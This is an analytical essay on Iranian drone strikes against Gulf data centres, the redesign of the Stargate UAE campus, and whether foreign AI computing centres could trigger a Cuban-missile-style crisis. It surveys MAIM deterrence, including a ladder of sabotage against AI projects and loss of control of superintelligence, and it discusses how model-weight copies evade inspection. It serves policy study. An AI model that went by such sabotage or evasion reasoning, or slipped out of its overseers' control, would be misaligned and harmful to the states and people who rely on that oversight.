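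### Confirmed damage and Iranian claims

Amazon confirmed two rounds of drone damage or disruption, in early March and on 23 March. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that claimed the attacks, said it had done more. The IRGC's claims in the table come from IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026), and Amazon's second confirmation comes from Bensinger's *Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity* (2026).

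| Date of event | Iranian claim | Company's response | Local authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | on 4 March, a strike on Amazon's site in Bahrain | Amazon confirmed two direct hits in the UAE and damage from a nearby strike in Bahrain | – |
| 23 March | – | Amazon confirmed disruption in Bahrain from drone activity, without describing any damage | – |
| 1 April | Amazon's site in Bahrain "destroyed" | Amazon declined to comment | Bahrain confirmed a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack |
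| about 2 April | a strike on Oracle's data centre in Dubai | Oracle made no immediate comment | Dubai denied an attack, then confirmed that debris had hit an Oracle building |

The strike of 1 April probably hit Amazon's operations in Bahrain. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, traces the report to one unnamed person who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) adds that the building struck was the headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that manages Amazon systems.

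MongoDB, a database company that rents Amazon's machines, kept a public log of the outage, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), which partly supports the claim that Iran "destroyed" the site. Until 25 March, MongoDB listed one zone in Bahrain as impaired. On 26 March it warned that its Bahrain systems might not work normally, and on 1 April it called them "not operational" and said that data stored only there could not be recovered. The decline had therefore started before the April strike. The log shows that the Bahrain region had failed, at least for this customer, but it does not give a cause or show that the site was destroyed.

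The claim about Oracle is weaker. Dubai's government called it "fake news". A day later it said that debris from an intercepted aircraft or missile had fallen on the front of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City and injured nobody, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. Debris damage to an office front is much less than a successful attack on a data centre, but Dubai's first denial was incomplete.

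### The threats of 31 March and 3 April

On 31 March, the day before the fire in Bahrain, the Guards threatened the facilities of 18 companies, which they accused of supplying targeting data for the assassination of Iranians. The list included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, along with non-technology companies such as Boeing and JP Morgan. G42 was one of two that were not American. Amazon is not among the 18 names that IntelliNews prints, though it had been on an earlier Iranian list of "legitimate targets".

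Three days later Iran threatened Stargate UAE itself. Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Guards released a video with satellite images of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), Iran would strike if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power stations and desalination plants.

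A truce brokered by Pakistan suspended the attacks on 8 April. Iran is not reported to have struck Stargate UAE, and nobody can say whether it would have done so or whether the threat made Trump more cautious. Iran was trying to prevent American bombing. It did not demand that G42 stop building or that OpenAI stay away, so its threat differed from proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage.

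### Iran's reasons and the evidence of military use

Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted to find out what part such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work. Several news organisations reported that the military had used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran.

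None of this shows that the buildings Iran hit were doing military work. Amazon can move work among its data centres around the world. It declined to comment on the Iranian statement. Responsible Statecraft writes that the cloud hosting Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the war. If the reports about Claude are right, that is true of Amazon's cloud as a whole, but nobody has shown that it is true of the data centres in the UAE or Bahrain.

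Iran probably did not know either. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence institute, judges it highly likely that Iran aimed at the UAE sites on purpose, since its drones were accurate enough to hit something so large. It thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using them, and suggests three other benefits Iran might have expected:

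- **Cost:** The strikes frightened investors away from the Gulf and hurt technology companies that matter to the American stock market.
- **Information:** Any visible effect on American or Israeli forces would have told Iran something about how they used the cloud.
- **Disruption:** People who could not pay for a taxi or reach their bank felt the war directly.

The first explanation fits Iran's choice of targets best. Chinese companies such as Alibaba also have data centres in the region, and Responsible Statecraft says that Iran did not attack them. Responsible Statecraft argues that Washington turned the Gulf's data centres into targets by making the host states choose the American side and then using commercial computing for war. The Guards' list included G42, which supports the point about the host states. But Amazon had opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, before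 the bargain over the campus. American ownership was probably enough to make them targets once the war had begun.

It is also unclear whether the strikes were legal. An attacker may strike a building that serves both civilians and an enemy's armed forces only if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. RUSI doubts that these strikes would have met that test even if the data centres had been running military work.

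### The redesign of the campus

A data centre is easy to disable from the air. Its cooling units and generators stand outside the main halls, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, told the *Financial Times* that destroying some of the chillers can take the whole site offline.

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, is confident that the Gulf states can defend data centres. By his figures, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, and only about one in twenty got through. The attacks on Amazon's sites are a reason for more caution, because two direct hits and a near miss caused months of disruption. If Iran sent 100 drones at one campus and the same share got through, about five would reach it.

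Emirati officials began to review their plans soon after the first attacks. On 11 September Reuters reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the UAE was quietly revising the campus. The first gigawatt would go ahead on the original site with more protection. The other four would probably go to a network of smaller data centres around the country. Officials were considering building some of the capacity underground and placing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and north-east. The redesign included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment, and would probably also include blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling systems. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or what it would cost.

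G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the first phase, the only part known to be under construction, continues in both, and G42 did not deny that the rest might move.

OpenAI's part is less certain. The company told Reuters that it was making "good progress" with the UAE, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported within days that OpenAI had not signed a lease. On 16 September, ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that, after the damage to similar sites, OpenAI had paused its plan to rent the centre.

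G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was still promoting the campus in late October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), published on the 26th. The plan was still for 5 gigawatts, with the first 200 megawatts due before the end of the year. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported on 3 November that OpenAI had signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi. These show that OpenAI has not abandoned the UAE, but they cover energy, investment and government services rather than a lease.

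Other investors were similarly divided. Pure DC, a British developer, paused decisions on expanding in Abu Dhabi, while the investment firm Brookfield kept its $20 billion partnership in Qatar. Soliman thinks the Gulf's cheap energy, state money and closeness to users in South Asia and East Africa will outlast the fear of attack. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

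### Targets in a war that had already begun

The attacks are good evidence that an enemy will target data centres built near it once fighting starts, but they are no evidence that building data centres near a rival leads to fighting. The war began on 28 February, and Iran hit the first data centre a day later, in retaliation. None of the accounts of the strikes names the data centres as a cause of the war.

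Iran also differs too much from the rivals of 1962 for a close comparison. Khrushchev and Kennedy each had to consider how the other's missiles affected the balance of power between them. Iran does not build AI models that compete with the leading American ones, so it had no position in the AI race for the campus to threaten. Washington had China in mind as the competitor when it set its terms, and China took no part in the attacks.

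The damaged data centres ran ordinary cloud services for banks, shops and governments, and perhaps some military work, so they were not clearly strategic AI capability. Stargate UAE fits that description much better, but it was unfinished and Iran only threatened it.

Iran's threat does have a precedent in the missile crisis. In October 1962, McNamara and Acheson both expected the Soviet Union to strike the Jupiter missiles in Turkey if the United States bombed Cuba. Iran openly made a similar link when it threatened to attack an American-backed site in the UAE if the United States bombed power stations in Iran. In both cases, the host state risked attack over a decision its larger partner would make.

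The Gulf governments had little say in that decision. According to Responsible Statecraft, they made clear early in the war that Washington had not consulted them before attacking Iran, and the truce talks in April reportedly took place without them. The superpowers treated Turkey and Cuba much the same way in 1962, but they settled before anyone bombed either country.

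## Whether AI computing centres near a rival could cause a similar crisis

Iran attacked data centres in a war that had already begun. A repeat of 1962 would start in peacetime, with one state placing part of its AI capability in a third country and a rival finding this so threatening that both prepared to fight. No such case exists yet, so the best available method is to ask which features of the missile crisis would apply to AI.

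### Three kinds of AI asset

The risk of a similar crisis depends largely on what the state places abroad. A training centre produces new frontier models, the most capable of their time. Other centres run finished models for users, who may include military planners and government hackers. A state could also just store model weights abroad. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with access can copy them like any other file.

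| | Training centre | Centre running models for military or cyber work | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | one large site, or several linked ones | can be spread over many sites | a few storage drives |
| What a rival could see | construction, power lines, cooling units | the same, but not what the machines are doing | nothing |
| Effect of destroying it | delays the next model | interrupts service until the work moves elsewhere | none if another copy exists |
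| Closest parallel in 1962 | missile sites under construction | working missiles | none |

In practice the first two overlap, because the same chips can train a model one month and run it the next.

### Nearness

An R-12 launched from Cuba could have reached Washington about 17 minutes sooner than an intercontinental missile launched from the Soviet Union.

An AI computing centre gains almost nothing from being near a rival. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to cover 10,000 km. Cables follow longer routes, and the answer has to travel back, but the total delay is still a fraction of a second. A large model often takes several seconds to write a reply, and a training run lasts for weeks or months. Someone using AI to plan an attack or break into a network would barely notice whether the machines were nearby or on another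 continent.

There are exceptions. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write that this delay does not significantly affect most AI use today, but they expect it to matter more for self-driving cars, industrial robots and real-time intelligence analysis. A nearby centre would also help local forces if an enemy cut the undersea cables.

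The rival gains much more from the short distance. To hit a data centre deep inside the United States, a distant rival would need saboteurs, hackers or long-range missiles, and a missile launch could look like the start of a nuclear war. A centre 250 km from the rival's coast is within range of cheap drones, like the ones that hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Khrushchev moved his missiles closer so that they could reach the United States, but moving AI centres closer to a rival would add little to their reach and make them much easier to attack.

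### A sudden shift in the balance

Forty launchers in Cuba would nearly have doubled the Soviet Union's first missile salvo against the United States, but would have added nothing to it if they had been kept at home. An AI training centre adds the same amount to its owner's power wherever it is, so a rival would have as much reason to fear one in Texas as one in Abu Dhabi. Location affects the balance of power only if the owner could not have built the centre at home, for example because it lacked electricity or chips.

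The United States does not currently depend on foreign sites in this way. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, and 14 per cent were in China. One more foreign campus would not change those shares much.

It is also unclear how well a rival could judge AI strength from computing power. In 1962 McNamara and the Joint Chiefs had the same missile count but disagreed about what it meant. Better algorithms can also make a model more capable without extra chips, so a rival that counted computing centres could badly misjudge who was ahead.

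A large training run might also need only a modest site. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 30,000 of them would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 96 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, a fifth of what the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus was due to use. From above, the site would look like an ordinary commercial data centre.

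An important advance might come from a new method, which satellites could not photograph. Computing power would still matter, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which can use far more chips than the final training run. A single computing centre is unlikely to suddenly change the balance of power, but a state with very few chips would struggle to keep up.

### The case for expecting sabotage

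*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states would attack each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They are concerned with superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

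Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that built superintelligence first might use it to invent weapons that overcame everyone else's defences, including nuclear ones. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger other countries as well. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would act before the project succeeded. Each state would know this about the others and hold back from an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

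They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. spying on a project's staff, messages and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as stealing weights or quietly spoiling a training run
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. physical attacks on those sites
5. wider attacks, or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because the lower steps would usually be enough. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, which would take three to five times as long as normal construction and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A bunker would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

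To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance what they would do at each step, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary online service. AI systems might carry out some of these inspections and report only whether a site had followed the rules, without revealing its secrets.

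A training centre abroad, near a rival, doesn't fit this argument well. If rivals would attack a bid for dominance, a state making one should keep its training centres as far from them as possible. But a foreign site would also be less risky to attack, because a rival could strike it without hitting the owner's own territory and might hope that the owner would respond with less than full force.

### Doubts about MAIM

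In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney say they think the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and has a known sender, but they point out that AI progress is gradual, so a state could approach superintelligence in small steps without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. The rival might not see the progress at all, or might misjudge what a new model could do.

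They also doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. A damaged project could rebuild or move its training to other sites. The attacker would risk a much larger war, since the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Governments also treat training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an act of war, and a threat of sabotage will not deter much until that changes.

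In comments under the article, defenders of the paper replied that at least one line is fairly clear: a project in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help, each improvement speeding up the next. They expected such a project to take months and to be visible to a rival's spies. They also argued that a short lead in time could become a large lead in ability once progress sped up, so being only six months behind would not reassure China much.

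Theft is harder to fit into the theory. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to, which would let it keep up without attacking anything. The theory's defenders answered that theft is a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. That seems fair as a definition, but it weakens the comparison with the missile crisis, because Kennedy could not have dealt with the R-12 missiles in Cuba by copying them.

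In a later review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tried to put numbers on the argument. He assumed that the United States was ahead and China was the possible saboteur, and gave his own estimate for each step, supposing that the earlier ones held:

| Step in the argument | Estimate |
|---|---|
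| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

The total is the product of the three (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These are one researcher's judgements, and the steps affect one another. Delaney notes, for example, that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The figure is therefore mainly useful for showing that several uncertain things must all happen.

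Delaney also saw merit in the replies. He wrote that a state can deter without drawing an exact line, since Russia is cautious even though it does not know precisely when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft. An attacker could also start with small cyberattacks to show where its limits were, but the other side might take them for a bluff or for the opening of a larger assault.

The location of the data centre changes the second step in two ways. Delaney expects fear of retaliation to restrain China most from attacking American soil, so an American centre in a third country would be a less risky target. China would also gain less from attacking it, because as long as most American computing stays at home, destroying a single foreign site would not delay American AI by six months. The gain would be larger against a state that did most of its frontier training abroad.

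### Secrecy

A large training centre is hard to hide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States. A rival would have most of that time to find the power lines and cooling equipment by satellite, whereas Soviet crews needed only weeks to prepare an R-12 site.

A data centre's use is easier to hide than its existence. In October 1962 analysts could match the sites at San Cristóbal with known missile bases in the Soviet Union. From a photograph of a data centre, analysts can estimate roughly how much power it uses, but they cannot tell whether its chips are training a frontier model, running a shopping service or helping to plan a war. The owner could announce the data centre but lie about who the customer is. A government that learned the truth from a spy might feel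 as deceived as Kennedy did but have weaker evidence to show the public.

### A readiness deadline

McNamara wanted any air strike to come before the missiles were ready, because a surviving missile could destroy an American city. A data centre cannot fire back, so finishing one would not suddenly make an attack on it more dangerous. Both governments in 1962 also worried about what local officers might do with the missiles. A data centre has no equivalent of those officers unless it is directing weapons.

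A rival considering an attack would still face a deadline, which is the end of the training run. Until then, an attack can delay the new model. Afterwards the owner can copy the weights to other countries, and destroying the building no longer removes the model. A rival that feared the model would therefore have to act before it could test how dangerous the model was. The deadline would also be hard to estimate, because the chips and software take time to set up and runs often start late or fail. An intelligence agency would have much less evidence of timing than American analysts had in 1962, when they could estimate the missiles' readiness from fuel trucks and launch stands.

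### Exposure to attack

Data centres are as exposed to attack as the Jupiter and R-12 missiles were, but their owner feels less pressure to act first because it can save copies of its models elsewhere.

An attack on a data centre might also kill few people or none, so a government might order one more readily than an attack on a missile base with thousands of soldiers around it. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, an August 2026 paper from the research institute Brookings, warns that reinforced buildings and air defences may not reliably stop a long campaign of attacks by cheap drones. It adds that no agreement with the host state can guarantee a site's physical safety.

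### The host's interests

Turkey and Cuba wanted the missiles for protection and status. Today's hosts of AI computing centres also want investment, jobs and a place in the AI industry. They have more control over the centres than İnönü or Castro had over the missiles. A host can tax the centre, apply its own laws to the data, or cut off the electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the possible influence of a group of hosts to that of the oil-exporting countries in OPEC, because losing even a small share of the world's computing would be painful.

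Brookings treats this influence as a risk for the United States. Local law may let a host demand data from companies, and a host could use its position to win concessions in an unrelated dispute. Threatening to move the machines in reply would carry little weight, because moving them would be slow and expensive. If the sites became important enough, Washington might also have to promise to defend them. The Jupiters gave Turkey some assurance of this kind, and such a promise would give a rival another reason to worry.

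### Where to build

Neither paper opposes building abroad. Brookings wants governments to decide which kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It plans to address that question in further papers over nine months, with funding from Google's charitable arm. One of its premises is that companies can train models almost anywhere, while the centres that run models to answer users' questions work better near those users. If so, companies have little technical reason to put training, the most valuable work, close to an enemy.

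Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to build with a broad group of democracies and avoid relying too heavily on the Gulf states, which they consider too close to China and too exposed to war. In their financial model, a year's delay to a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States costs more than $500 million, over 5 per cent of its lifetime value. Speed therefore matters more than cheap electricity or low taxes, which explains why companies build in the Gulf anyway. The Emirates built slightly faster and came out only 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States. But a war that delayed construction by six months would put them 1.7 per cent behind, and a longer war would put them 7.8 per cent behind.

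A coalition of democracies would not remove the problem of nearness, because it would include South Korea and Japan, and Seoul is less than 1,000 km from Beijing. Centres moved there from the Gulf would be out of Iran's range but well within China's. South Korea and Japan both have defence treaties with the United States, which ought to make an attack less likely, but much more serious if it happened.

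### Whether a lagging state would use foreign sites to catch up

Placing missiles in Cuba was a quick way for Khrushchev to make up for his shortage of long-range missiles. China has a similar shortage of AI chips. It has the engineers, land and electricity, but American export controls keep it from buying the best chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

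Chinese companies have responded by using Nvidia's chips in other countries. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* relays a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia. The Chinese magazine *Caijing*, in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), describes the practice as training abroad and running the finished models at home. It cites an estimate that contracted data-centre capacity in Johor, in southern Malaysia, had risen from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. Not all of this capacity serves Chinese customers. Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (August 2026) reported that Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

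Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using the equivalent of between 670,000 and 9 million H100 chips through cloud providers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million for China as a whole. Epoch AI's totals for China exclude rented foreign computing, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

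The practice became a public dispute in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Stan (2026) reported in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired servers as well as using them remotely, and had broken export rules. According to *Caijing*, renting alone was mostly legal at the time, because the rules covered moving chips rather than using them over the internet.

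Washington closed much of that gap on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing than about 760 H100s provide. Centres already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties, including import restrictions.

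Earlier that month, Chinese firms had hurried to rent capacity before any new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Moonshot was reportedly looking for chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Within days of the announcement, it dropped a $150 million deal in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. By 2 December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving money to Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026).

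So a lagging state's companies already use foreign sites to catch up, and the leading state has moved to stop them. This only partly resembles the Cuban case. The sites are closer to China than to the United States, and commercial firms arranged most of the deals. The chips are also American, so the Commerce Department could restrict them by publishing a rule, whereas Kennedy had to send the Navy to stop deliveries. Like the quarantine, the rule is better at stopping new equipment than at removing what has already arrived.

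A confrontation would become more likely if China could fill foreign data centres with its own chips. Washington would then have no chip supply to cut off, and would have to choose between pressuring the host countries, sabotaging the centres, and accepting them. China is unlikely to manage this for some years because Huawei makes too few chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

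### Something to trade

The 1962 deal worked partly because the Jupiters were worth little to Kennedy and he could have them removed within six months. The United States and China could each find AI centres in third countries to give up. But most of these belong to companies or to the host country, and a government that forced them to close would have to deal with owners, lenders and customers. That would make it almost impossible to keep a trade secret, as Robert Kennedy did.

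An open trade would be easier to arrange, and it would give the hosts a say. They might refuse, as Castro refused inspectors, or ask for compensation, as the Turkish generals did.

### A removal that both sides can check

In November 1962 American sailors counted 42 missiles on the decks of Soviet ships. Inspectors could count chips the same way, since chips are physical objects with serial numbers. This would not work for a model's weights, because someone could send a copy abroad and leave the original in place for inspectors to see. *Caijing* gives the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in a model. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which one or two ordinary hard drives can hold. A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could send a complete copy in about 37 minutes.

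Export law offers little help, because a government can use it to punish a company for sending model weights abroad but not to show a rival that no copy exists. The United States created an export category for some model weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and deleted it in the November 2026 rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Commerce Department had also imposed a worldwide licence requirement on Anthropic by June, covering every foreign person, and one of the company's customers went to court to overturn it.

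### A hypothetical case

Suppose a state that has fallen behind in AI secretly builds a training centre in a friendly country, 300 km from the leading state's coast. It chooses the site because the host has spare electricity and a port, and accepts the short distance to its rival as a drawback. It plans to install 100,000 chips it has made itself. The host calls the building a commercial data centre, and the lagging state denies any involvement.

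The leading state's intelligence service learns the truth from an informant when 40,000 chips are in place. Its analysts expect the first training run to start in eight weeks and believe the model will be able to do AI research by itself. Two months earlier, the state's president had publicly promised not to accept such a secret project in the region.

The president could privately demand that the centre be removed, but the lagging state might stall while its engineers worked. A naval blockade would be less effective than in 1962 because the remaining 60,000 chips could arrive by air. If 72 chips fill a rack weighing 1.4 tonnes, the racks would weigh about 1,200 tonnes in total, and a dozen large cargo planes could carry them. A warship can stop a freighter without killing anyone, but a fighter has few ways to stop a cargo plane that refuses to turn back. The Navy could still delay the heavy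 electrical transformers, which usually travel by sea.

The president would also have an option that Kennedy lacked, a cyberattack on the cooling system. It might gain several weeks and avoid a public confrontation. It might also fail, or convince the lagging state that an air strike was next.

Several facts would decide whether this became a crisis:

| | Crisis more likely | Crisis less likely |
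|---|---|---|
| What the leading state expects from the model | a lead it could never close | something close to its own models |
| How it learned of the centre | discovery after a denial | an announcement with inspections |
| What its president had said | a specific public warning | general expressions of concern |
| What it can do without an attack | stop some deliveries at sea | cut off the chips by refusing a licence |
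| Who is at the site | the lagging state's troops | the host's technicians |
| Where else the training could happen | nowhere soon | at home within weeks |

The last row matters most in judging whether an attack would make sense. Khrushchev could not threaten Washington with R-12s from Soviet soil, so removing them from Cuba solved Kennedy's problem. If the lagging state could take its chips home and train the same model there, forcing the centre to close would save the president's reputation but delay the model by perhaps a few months.

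The two governments might still agree to a trade in which the leading state promises to close one of its own centres near the lagging state. If the first training run has not started, inspectors can watch the chips leave, and there is no new model to hide. Once the run has started, engineers will regularly save copies of the unfinished model so that they don't lose all their work if a machine breaks. Someone could send a copy to another data centre and finish the training there.

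Inspectors could ask for records of the training run and try to confirm that no copy of the model had left, but they would depend on logs that the other side kept. They could check more reliably for large groups of chips, which the lagging state would need to finish the model or run it at scale. That would require inspecting data centres on the lagging state's own territory as well as the host's, and neither superpower accepted anything like that in 1962.

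The leading state might accept some uncertainty, as the United States did when it let the Soviet warheads leave without seeing them. A hidden warhead would have been useless without a missile or an aircraft to carry it, whereas a hidden copy of the model would need only chips, which the lagging state would now have back. The copy would lose value as newer models overtook it, so the leading state might settle for strict limits on computing and a delay of a year or two, even though it would never know whether it had got every copy.
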